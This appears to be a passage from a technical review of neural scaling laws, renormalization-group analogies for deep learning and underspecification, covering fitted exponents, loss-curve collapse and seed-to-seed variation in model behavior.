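However, the logits of the Pythia models stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The derivation covers only growing logits, so it doesn't apply to the later stage. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in their small model when they added weight decay, and they attribute the continued fall in loss to weights rotating toward the right directions. They have only a heuristic argument that rotation should give the same exponent.

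### From width and depth to a law for compute

For width, Liu and Gore rely on superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then overlap. In m dimensions the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/m, so the interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m. For depth, they draw on evidence that the layers of a transformer make similar small corrections. If the errors of ℓ layers are independent, averaging them leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. Layers that approximated one smooth transformation would give ℓ^(−3) instead. The full formula is

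L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

It leads to a law for the computing budget in two steps, each a trade-off between terms.

The first step is to find the best shape for a model of a given size. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. Splitting the width term c_m/m in half gives three numbers, c_m/(2m), c_m/(2m) and the depth term c_ℓ/ℓ, whose product is proportional to 1/(m²ℓ) and so is constant for fixed N. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the width term should be twice the depth term. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and the two terms combine into c_N/N^(1/3).

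The second step divides the budget between model size and data. If the model sees each token once and the batch size and learning rate stay the same, D is proportional to τ, and the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. At fixed C, the product of the two terms is fixed, so again they should be equal. Their sum is

L − L₀ = 2 √(c_N c_D) (6/C)^(1/6).

The reducible loss thus falls as C^(−1/6), while N and D both grow as C^(1/2). Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much computation, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much. Everything else depends on the coefficients, and with the values Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla runs, a model should be about 64 times as wide as it is deep and train on about 36 tokens per parameter.

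### How well the fits separate nearby exponents

Liu and Gore fitted their formula with the exponents fixed in advance, and it described all three sets of models well. The fits with free exponents in their appendices are a stricter test:

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
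| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The data exponents are close to 1/3 in both families, which is good evidence against a value such as 0.19 for these runs. The estimated depth exponent is inconsistent with 3 but could easily be 0.7 or 1.3. The parameter exponent for Farseer, a separately designed family of language models, is three standard errors below the predicted 1/3, too far for the two to agree, although Liu and Gore call it broadly consistent. They also left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, and chose how many to drop so that the fitted parameters would be as precise as possible.

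The compute law has the weakest test, because the constant L₀ can be adjusted to make nearby exponents fit almost as well. With the exponent fixed at 1/6, the law accounts for 99.95% of the variance in seven Chinchilla points and 99.5% in 18 Farseer points, over slightly more than three orders of magnitude in compute. But if seven evenly spaced points over such a range followed C^(−1/6) exactly, a law with exponent 0.2 would still account for 99.9% of their variance.

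The form of the fit can affect the exponent as much as the data does. On the Chinchilla runs, the data exponent is 0.28 in the original fit, 0.34 in Liu and Gore's and 0.37 in the refit. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size, the exponent mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Their fits had several times less error than the two-variable formula, but many more parameters. The differences grow with extrapolation. After a thousandfold increase in data, an exponent of 0.28 leaves 14% of the data term and 0.37 leaves 8%.

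Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories describe different stages of training. Early on, the model's outputs are still flat, and the structure of the data sets the exponent. Later, the outputs become peaked and the softmax sets it instead. This is possible, but the two groups also measured different things. Cagnetta and colleagues made sure that only the amount of data, not model size or computation, limited the network's performance. In Liu and Gore's setting, the model sees new data at every step, so a data exponent is really an exponent for training time. A single experiment that varied unique data and training steps separately would help settle the matter.

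### Changing the learner and the task

Other experiments suggest that neither the data nor a generic mechanism determines the exponent alone. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node in random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. Each step goes to a uniformly chosen neighbor of the current node. Neither the node frequencies nor the transition probabilities follow a power law, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and power laws fitted the loss far better than exponential curves did. Scaling laws therefore do not require power laws in the data.

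The exponent also depends on the learner. A program that counted how often each node follows each other node would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformer's exponent on the same task was 0.75. It has to learn by gradient descent that the next node depends only on the current one, which is built into the counting program.

To test how the task affects scaling exponents, researchers trained two-layer transformers on four increasingly realistic kinds of text. The simplest was generated from the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens, the next two were generated by small transformers, and the last was real text. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 on the simplest text to 0.55 on the next, and was 0.50 on both the richer synthetic text and real text. The data exponent changed less, from 0.55 to 0.41. The drop in the parameter exponent is hard to reconcile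 with a theory that predicts the same parameter exponent for all data, unless the simpler tasks belong to another universality class.

The parameterization may also matter. On real text, the parameter exponent was about 0.35 with standard parameterization and about 0.5 with µP. If this held at scale, the best model size would grow more slowly than the dataset. But the µP runs also used shorter contexts and smaller batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the parameterization. Barkeshli and colleagues describe it as preliminary, and add that searching separately for the best optimizer at each model size might remove the power law in N altogether, since small models often fail to learn a solution they could represent.

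The lazy and feature-learning regimes can also have different exponents. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyzes a solvable model in which feature learning roughly doubles the exponent for training time on targets that are very hard for the initial kernel, but doesn't change it on easier targets. Lavie and colleagues list data preprocessing as another influence on the exponents.

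Comparisons of architectures have mixed results. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, found that better models shifted the error curve without changing its exponent. LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before transformers, seem to be an exception. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the two architectures have different compute-optimal scaling exponents, but that many other innovations made little difference to scaling.

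Cagnetta and colleagues' theory could explain these results. An LSTM that makes poor use of distant tokens violates the theory's assumption about context, so it would fall outside the class. Changes that don't affect how a model uses context would change only the coefficient. Under this interpretation, architectures with the same bottleneck share an exponent, and the exponent changes when a new design removes that bottleneck.

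An exponent may not even be constant for a single model family. Caballero and colleagues use a formula in which the loss follows one power law up to a break and gradually changes to another after it. In one variable, with a single break and the irreducible loss subtracted, it can be written

y = b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

The exponent is c₀ when x is far below d and c₀ + c₁ when x is far above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. The formula reportedly extrapolates much more accurately than the usual one across many tasks and architectures. The number of breaks is adjustable, so the formula doesn't explain any particular exponent. It does show the risk of treating a slope measured over a limited range as a constant.

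### Loss curves that collapse onto one curve

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared whole loss curves, which contain much more information than final losses, for models of different sizes. They trained each model for the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, subtracted the irreducible loss, and rescaled each curve so that both the training time and the remaining loss ended at 1. The curves fell almost exactly on top of one another.

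A sum of two power laws explains why. Let the reducible loss after t tokens be t^(−μ) + p^(−ν) for a model with p parameters, in suitable units. With the best use of computation, the first term at the end of training is always r = ν/μ times the second. At a fraction x of the way through training, the rescaled loss is therefore

(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1),

which doesn't contain p. With μ = ν = 1/3, every model has 1.5 times its final reducible loss after an eighth of its training.

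If the training time grows with model size at the wrong rate, the ratio of the two terms changes with size and the collapse fails. For transformers trained to predict chess moves, raising the exponent that links training tokens to parameters from 1.02 to 1.2 hardly worsened the final losses but visibly separated the curves. For fully connected networks, using one learning rate for all widths instead of µP also separated the curves, even at small sizes where the final losses were nearly identical. The collapse is therefore a more sensitive check on scaling than the final loss.

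When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled loss curves of different models agreed better than the unscaled curves of the same model trained with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It occurs because each curve is divided by its own final loss. Random fluctuations late in training affect both the curve and the final loss, so they largely cancel, and a small learning rate adds little new noise before the end.

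Vyas and colleagues had found that narrow networks gradually fall behind wide ones when all train for the same time. Here training time grows with size, and the agreement lasts throughout. But the result covers only one recipe at several sizes, and the transformers had just 10 to 80 million parameters. Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve, and the curve's shape depends on the exponents, so the collapse can't show that two architectures or datasets share exponents.

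### Predicting one loss from another

A comparison of two losses can remove the dependence on scale. Suppose a model's loss on Wikipedia is E₁ + aN^(−α) and its loss on computer code is E₂ + bN^(−β). Eliminating N gives

L₂ − E₂ = K (L₁ − E₁)^(β/α), where K = b/a^(β/α).

Models of all sizes then lie on one curve. If an architectural change has the same effect as making the model larger, it moves the model along this curve.

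In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) tested which choices change the curve relating one loss to another. The pretraining data had by far the largest effect. Model size and optimizer settings had little effect, as did the choice between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention. This is a strong form of universality across architectures, but it doesn't extend to how fast the losses fall. Two architectures can lie on the same curve even if one needs ten times the computation to reach a given point.

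### A fixed law and a changing recipe

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pretraining loss of successive base models on OpenAI's own code. The same month, METR, which evaluates AI systems, analyzed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would instead suggest a slowdown.

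The slowdown follows from the formula. If the reducible loss R falls as C^(−1/6), its rate of decline is R/6 times the rate at which ln C grows. When computation grows by the same factor every year, ln C grows at a constant rate, so the decline slows as R shrinks. If computation had been growing fourfold a year, making the loss fall seven times faster from the same level would require computation to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, a year, so more computation alone is an unlikely explanation.

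A scaling law doesn't rule out such an acceleration, because it describes the scaling of one recipe, meaning a given architecture, optimizer, training schedule and mixture of data. A company's record combines one or a few points from each of many recipes. Better recipes can make the loss in that record fall faster than any single law predicts, even if every recipe has the same exponent. With an exponent of 1/6, lowering the coefficient by 10% has the same effect as using 1.9 times as much computation, and lowering it by 20% has the same effect as using almost four times as much. This is why Liu and Gore want researchers to focus on coefficients. They cite the optimizer Muon, which appears to speed up training by a constant factor compared with Adam while leaving the exponent about the same.

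OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, training recipes will change even faster, and a curve fitted to past models will poorly predict the performance of the next model.

The record alone can't show whether the exponent has changed. A new recipe might have a larger exponent, a smaller coefficient or both, and researchers can't tell which from one model per recipe. A lower loss could also reflect the choice of test text, since a training mixture with more code would lower the loss on code without making the model better at predicting other text. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the old and new recipes and compare their losses on several kinds of text.

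## The renormalization group as analogy and as calculation

The renormalization group (RG) shows which differences between two systems fade at large scales and which persist. Kenneth Wilson turned it into a method of calculation in the early 1970s, building on an idea from Leo Kadanoff. A similar method for networks might determine whether a new architecture changes a scaling exponent or only a coefficient. Attempts to build one range from loose comparisons to working calculations.

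### Block spins

Kadanoff's idea is easiest to see in the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins vᵢ that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(J Σ vᵢvⱼ), where the sum runs over neighboring pairs. A larger coupling J makes neighbors more likely to agree, and raising the temperature lowers J.

An RG step first coarse-grains the grid by replacing each 2 × 2 block of spins with a single spin, for example by majority vote. It then rescales the grid to restore the original spacing between spins. The new spins approximately follow an Ising model with different couplings, and repeating the step makes the couplings flow.

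For a single line of spins, the flow has an exact formula. Remove every second spin. If the two neighbors of a removed spin agree, adding up the weights of its two possible values gives 2 cosh 2J, and if they disagree it gives 2. A direct coupling J' between the neighbors has the same effect when

e^(2J') = cosh 2J.

If J starts at 1, successive steps reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. Spins far enough apart are almost independent, however strong the initial coupling.

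On a two-dimensional grid, J flows to zero if it starts below a critical value of about 0.441 and grows without limit if it starts above it. If J starts exactly at the critical value, the couplings approach a fixed point, where further steps change nothing and the spins look statistically the same at every magnification.

Near a fixed point, a relevant perturbation grows with each step, an irrelevant one shrinks, and a marginal one stays the same. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give an example with a toy model of images. The negative log-probability of an image x is, up to a constant,

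H = ∫ [y₀x² + y₁(∇x)² + y₂(∇²x)² + …] d²r.

Averaging over blocks of b × b pixels and rescaling multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by 4. After five steps, y₂ is about a thousandth of its original value, so two classes of image that differ only in y₂ are almost indistinguishable.

The same reasoning explains why different materials share exponents. Let t be a magnet's distance from its critical temperature, and suppose each step multiplies t by 2^y. Each step also halves the correlation length, which is the distance, in grid spacings, over which spins influence one another. A magnet whose t is smaller by a factor of 2^y needs one more step to reach the same state, so its correlation length was twice as long to begin with. The correlation length is therefore proportional to t^(−1/y).

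The number y is a property of the fixed point. Materials whose other differences are all irrelevant flow to the same fixed point and share the exponent, even if one is a fluid and another a magnet. The coefficient depends on where each material started, so it isn't shared.

### A mapping onto stacked Boltzmann machines

Deep networks also turn detailed inputs into coarser descriptions, layer by layer. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made the comparison precise for restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), an early type of network that models data without labels. An RBM has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h, and each unit is +1 or −1. The probability of a combination is e^(−E(v,h)) divided by a constant, where

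E(v, h) = Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ.

Training adjusts b, w and c to bring the distribution of the visible units close to that of the data. Engineers build a deep network by training each new RBM on the hidden units of the one below.

The physics in the mapping is variational RG, an approximate method that Kadanoff introduced. It couples the original spins v to a smaller set of new spins h through an adjustable function T(v, h). If the original spins have probability e^(−H(v))/Z, the energy function H' of the new spins follows from

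e^(−H'(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

An exact RG step satisfies the trace condition, which requires Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v. Mehta and Schwab's mapping is the substitution

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v).

The right-hand side of the equation for H' then becomes Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h)), which is the RBM's distribution over its hidden units, up to a constant factor. The coarse spins and the hidden units therefore have the same distribution. If the trace condition also holds, the RBM reproduces the data distribution exactly.

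This identity is correct, but it holds for any weights, trained or untrained, so it doesn't show that training finds weights that preserve large-scale features and discard small ones. Mehta and Schwab note that it holds for any Boltzmann machine. Also, the goal of variational RG is to preserve the free energy, −ln Z, which is a single number, while the goal of RBM training is to match a whole distribution.

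The evidence about training came from an experiment in which Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40 × 40 Ising configurations slightly above the critical temperature. The architecture contained no information about which spins were neighbors. A penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to connect to only a few spins, but it didn't favor spins that were close together. Yet each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. The 25 top units were enough to reconstruct the rough large-scale pattern of a configuration.

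### The dispute over the mapping

Lin and colleagues objected that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, because physicists decide which quantities they want to preserve before they discard anything. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, for example, they can keep its temperature and ignore the positions of some 10²³ particles. On this view, RG is a form of supervised feature extraction, whereas an RBM trains without being told which quantities to preserve.

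They also gave a counterexample in which adding hidden variables preserves Z but changes the distribution of the data. A minimal version has one visible spin, v, that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so H = 0 and Z = 2. We can add a hidden spin and give each of the two combinations with v = +1 a weight of 3/4 and each of the two with v = −1 a weight of 1/4. The four weights still add up to 2, but v is now +1 three-quarters of the time.

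Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough but replied that they had never claimed it was. Their mapping uses a stronger requirement, the trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the minimal version of the counterexample, the sum over the hidden spin is 1.5 for v = +1 and 0.5 for v = −1, when it should be 1 for both. They also acknowledged that their 2014 paper had mistakenly presented the two conditions as equivalent, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

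The reply answers the counterexample but not the objection about supervision. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) gives a later example that is harder to dismiss. It shows that the equations behind the mapping also hold when the hidden units are independent of the visible ones. In the simplest case, coin tosses determine every hidden unit. The trace condition holds and the visible distribution is exactly right, but the hidden units contain no information about the data. The equations therefore can't be used to tell a good coarse-graining from a useless one.

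### Tests on the Ising model

Whether trained RBMs resemble RG must then be tested by experiment. De Mello Koch and colleagues used the Ising model because physicists know its critical correlations exactly. In one test, they passed configurations of 100 spins back and forth between the two layers of a trained RBM. Earlier studies had found that this process drives configurations toward the critical temperature, whereas RG drives them away from it because a deviation from the critical temperature is a relevant perturbation. RG also reduces the number of spins, which stayed at 100 in this test.

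At the critical point, the correlation between two spins at distance r falls as r^(−1/4). The correlation between local energies, each a spin multiplied by the sum of its neighbors, falls as r^(−2). From distance 1 to distance 4, the spin correlation drops by 29% and the energy correlation by 94%, so the energy correlation mostly reflects structure at short distances. The RBM's configurations reproduced the spin correlation well, but the exponent estimated for the energy correlation did not converge, however long the process ran.

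De Mello Koch and colleagues also compared an RBM stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units to two rounds of block averaging on 32 × 32 grids. In both cases, each coarse unit was correlated with a local patch of the original spins, and the patches had similar profiles. But the RBM's correlation curves had a constant offset that they couldn't explain, and some hidden units appeared to respond to more than one patch.

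The resemblance is therefore partial, and it is strongest for large-scale statistics. It also depends on the data having a natural notion of distance. De Mello Koch and colleagues point out that for other kinds of data, it may be unclear what "local" means.

### Flow through the layers of a network

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2022) use renormalization group ideas in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* to calculate how ordinary networks behave at finite width. In their flow, which runs from layer to layer, averaging over one layer's weights and units gives the distribution of inputs to the next layer's units, much as averaging over fine spins gives the distribution of coarse ones. A layer doesn't have to be smaller than the one before it, so the analogy with block spins is loose, and they call the process "representation group flow".

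At infinite width, the flow is the kernel recursion of the Gaussian-process limit, which for a single input tracks K, the variance of a unit's input. Roberts and colleagues choose v and b, which set the variances of the weights and biases, so that signals neither explode nor vanish and the correlations between inputs don't quickly approach a fixed value. They call this setting critical. The behavior of K at criticality sorts nonlinearities into universality classes:

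- ReLU and other functions made of two straight lines that meet at the origin keep K constant. For ReLU, this requires v = 2 and b = 0.
- Tanh and the sine function require v = 1 and b = 0, and K then shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers passed. The exponent is the same for both, but the coefficient is 1/2 for tanh and 1 for the sine.
- GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have a fixed point that attracts K from one side and repels it from the other.

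The sigmoid belongs to none of these classes because it has no critical setting.

At finite width, K is an average over n random units, so it varies between random seeds. For ReLU, each layer multiplies K by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. Over L layers, the relative variance of K grows to about 5L/n, as long as this is small. With 10 layers of 1,000 units, K typically deviates by 22% from its infinite-width value. For tanh, the relative variance is about 2L/(3n), so K typically deviates by 8% in a network of the same size.

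Both results depend on the ratio L/n, the theory's expansion parameter. A network with 20 layers of 2,000 units is as far from the infinite-width limit as one with 10 layers of 1,000, even though it is wider.

Feature learning also depends on the ratio L/n. When L/n is zero, the NTK does not change during training. To first order in L/n, it changes as the weights move, so the network acts like a kernel method whose kernel adapts to the data. Fluctuations between seeds also grow with L/n, and as the ratio approaches 1 they become too large for the expansion. Roberts and colleagues therefore conclude that L/n should be small but not zero in a good network.

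This is a real calculation with testable numbers, but its universality classes describe networks before training. They show which nonlinearities let a signal survive many layers, not which features a network will learn. The theory also starts from the lazy limit, where the kernel is frozen, and treats feature learning as a small correction, which makes it a poor starting point for networks trained under µP.

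### Renormalizing a learning curve

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply RG to trained networks to find how the loss falls with the number of training examples m. They start from a very wide network in the lazy regime, trained with added noise until the distribution of its weights stops changing. They then write its output as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, in order of decreasing eigenvalue λₖ. On average, the network learns a fraction

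λₖ / (λₖ + s²/m)

of the target's k-th component, where s² sets the strength of the noise and the regularization.

The theory assumes that λₖ falls as k^(−1−α) and that the square of the target's k-th component falls as k^(−1−β). For example, if λₖ = k^(−1.2) and m/s² = 1,000, the network learns 98% of the 10th component, half of the 316th and 2% of the 10,000th. With ten times as much data, the component it learns half of moves from about the 316th to the 2,154th.

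The order of the eigenvalues corresponds to length in a magnet. Coarse-graining removes the components with the smallest eigenvalues, which the network cannot learn from the available data. Rescaling relabels the remaining components so the list has its original size. The procedure stops at the halfway point, when only learnable components are left.

In the lazy limit, the components don't affect one another, so removing some of them doesn't change the rest. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore add a weak interaction,

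mU (Σₖ Δₖ²)²,

where Δₖ is the error in the k-th component and U is small. Finite width produces a term of this kind, and so does a small change to the loss function. With the interaction, the removed components leave a trace, mainly by changing the effective regularization of those that remain.

In physics, rescaling by a factor ℓ normally multiplies an interaction's strength by ℓ^γ, where γ is its scaling dimension. The interaction here has no single γ, because it pairs each component only with itself. Rescaling spreads that pairing over about ℓ neighboring components. Their average errors are nearly equal, so their contributions add up to give a factor of ℓ. Random fluctuations in different components are independent, so their contribution doesn't gain this factor.

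Peraza Coppola and colleagues replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, which for this interaction runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. In the case they treat in most detail, β = 1 + α, so α = 0.2 gives an interval from 1.4 to 2.4. Removing 90% of the components then strengthens the interaction by a factor of 25 to 251. The interaction is relevant because the whole interval lies above zero.

More data moves the network toward a Gaussian limit even though the interaction is relevant. When more components are learnable, the procedure stops sooner and the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore approach the same Gaussian process as m increases, and this fixed point is the universality result.

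Convergence to it can be slow. With the values α = 0.2 and β = 0.3 used in the simulations, the largest term in the loss falls as m^(−1/6) and the slowest-decaying correction falls as m^(−1/3). Halving the correction relative to the largest term takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues warn that the deviations may be significant for any realistic dataset.

In the simulations, the RG calculation predicted the average error of each component better than the Gaussian theory did, with or without a first-order correction. The flow equations also gave the changes to the regularization and U that would make a system with 500 examples have the same average error in each component as one with 1,000, and the simulated errors matched. Like the transfer of learning rates under µP, this relates a small training run to a larger one, but so far only with strong regularization.

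The theory covers only weakly nonlinear networks, meaning those that stay close to the Gaussian theory, and data with power-law spectra. It also ignores random differences between datasets and predicts the same error on training and test data. The exponents depend on α and β, which the theory takes as given, so it doesn't explain the exponents of real models. If β is negative, the fixed point becomes unstable. This fits the solvable model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, in which feature learning changes the training-time exponent only for very hard targets.

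At the fixed point the kernel is frozen, so the network learns no features. In the heuristic theory of Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, more data instead makes hidden units align with the target. Both accounts could be correct, because width and data grow differently in each. But the Gaussian fixed point can't be a general description of training on large datasets.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues also say that neither data nor networks have a precise, agreed definition of scale. They use the order of the kernel's eigenvalues as the scale, while Roberts and colleagues use depth. A perturbation that is irrelevant on one of these scales might be relevant on the other.

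### Features at a chosen resolution

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a research agenda that includes finding the right scale. They want to use RG as a guide for building tools that find features in trained networks, with guarantees about what the tools leave out. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics.

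A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers interpret each entry as a feature. The features depend on the dictionary's size. In a larger dictionary, a single "scientist" feature can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to an RG flow run toward finer detail, and they want the autoencoder's resolution to match the finest structure the network has learned.

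In their proposal, the user supplies a set of candidate features, a scale with a cutoff, the behaviors or other measurements to preserve, and a tolerable error. The method returns a shorter list of features, ranked by relevance to those measurements, and a bound on the influence of everything it discarded. A feature can therefore be relevant to one behavior and irrelevant to another. The proposal answers Lin and colleagues' objection to the 2014 mapping, because the user has to specify in advance what the coarse-graining should preserve.

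The bound is the most ambitious part. It would put a fixed limit on how much changes to the discarded features alone could alter the chosen measurement, a property Greenspan and colleagues call separation of scales. If the bound held for every input, it would cover even rare failures.

Ranking features by their variance would not be enough. Suppose an activation has size 10 on one input in a million and is zero on all others. Its mean square is 0.0001, so a cutoff based on variance would discard it and keep directions with a variance of 1, even if it determines what the network does on that one input. Staats and colleagues found that small singular values of weight matrices can matter, which suggests a similar danger. Greenspan and colleagues list this kind of failure among the risks and borrow the physicists' term "dangerously irrelevant" for a feature that shrinks under coarse-graining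 but still affects large-scale behavior.

The agenda has yet to produce either of its main products, a toy model that shows how features combine and coarsen across scales and a general tool for finding such structure in real models. Greenspan and colleagues haven't settled on a scale either. Their clearest example of RG-like behavior is the diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and adds finer detail as it removes the noise, which makes the noise level a natural scale. For language models, they suggest several candidates, including context length and the order of kernel eigenvalues, and think the right scale may combine more than one.

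They acknowledge that networks may have no fixed points of the kind that produce universality in physics, and that guarantees proved in simple settings may weaken in realistic ones. The bound they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic, which is weaker than the worst-case guarantee in their title.

Vaintrob, one of Greenspan's coauthors, worked with Hänni to prove something close to the desired bound for idealized mean-field learners, where random noise can replace the weak directions in each unit. A tool for real models would need a comparable bound for deep networks trained by gradient descent.

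## Networks with the same loss that behave differently

Suppose that one token in 100,000 tests some particular behavior, such as naming the right antidote to a poison. One model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and another gives it 0.01. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is 0.01 nats for the first model and 4.61 for the second. If the models have the same loss on all other tokens, their average losses differ by about 0.00005 nats.

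Changing the random seed affects the loss far more than losing the behavior does. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter language model five times with different seeds. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027, nearly 60 times the effect of the lost behavior. The behavior would have to matter for one token in 1,700 to change the loss by that much. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0032 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separately drawn sets of text. Even the smallest of these is more than four times the effect of the lost behavior.

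Ajroldi and colleagues' validation set has about 840 million tokens, so roughly 8,400 of them would test a behavior this rare. Averaging the loss over those tokens alone would show a rise from 0.01 to 4.6, but this requires knowing which tokens to average.

### What the loss does determine

Let p be the true distribution of the next token in some context and q the model's prediction. The expected loss splits into two parts,

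L = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

and both are averages over contexts. The entropy H(p) is the same for every model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss, and it is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a statement about probabilities:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2).

The total variation TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of tokens. The inequality also holds for averages over contexts, so an average excess of 0.02 nats means an average total variation of at most 0.1. This bound is nearly the best possible, since predicting 60% heads for a fair coin gives an excess of 0.0204 nats and a total variation of exactly 0.1.

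This universality theorem requires almost no assumptions, but in practice it is a weak constraint. Any two models with an excess loss of 0.02 nats, whatever their architectures, differ by at most 0.2 on average.

One reason is that nobody knows the entropy of real text. Fits to language-model training runs have given estimates of 1.69 and 1.82 nats for the irreducible loss. These estimates differ by more than six times the excess in the example. For a model with a loss of 2.13, the bound on the average total variation is 0.47 using the first estimate and 0.39 using the second.

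The bound also applies only to the average over tokens. With an excess loss of 0.02 nats, a model can assign a probability of only 0.01 to a token that is certain to come next, as long as this happens no more than once in about 230 tokens. The divergence for a passage is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, so 100 tokens at 0.02 nats each give 2 nats. Pinsker's bound on total variation is then 1, which is the maximum possible value.

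Finally, the average covers only contexts from the training distribution. If a prompt has no chance of occurring there, a model's response to it has no effect on the loss.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI examples, every run's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

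McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to defeat shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Every run scored at least 99% on pairs of a passive sentence and its active form, where matching words gives the right answer. The training data apparently did little to penalize this shortcut, so reliance on it varied by chance from run to run.

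The runs seem to have found different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful runs used syntax, while the others treated a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. Later work found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on data from other distributions, and the procedure does not distinguish between them.

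In one of their experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on altered versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
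| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

A seed's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones. More pretraining data didn't solve the problem either. A larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between seeds, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

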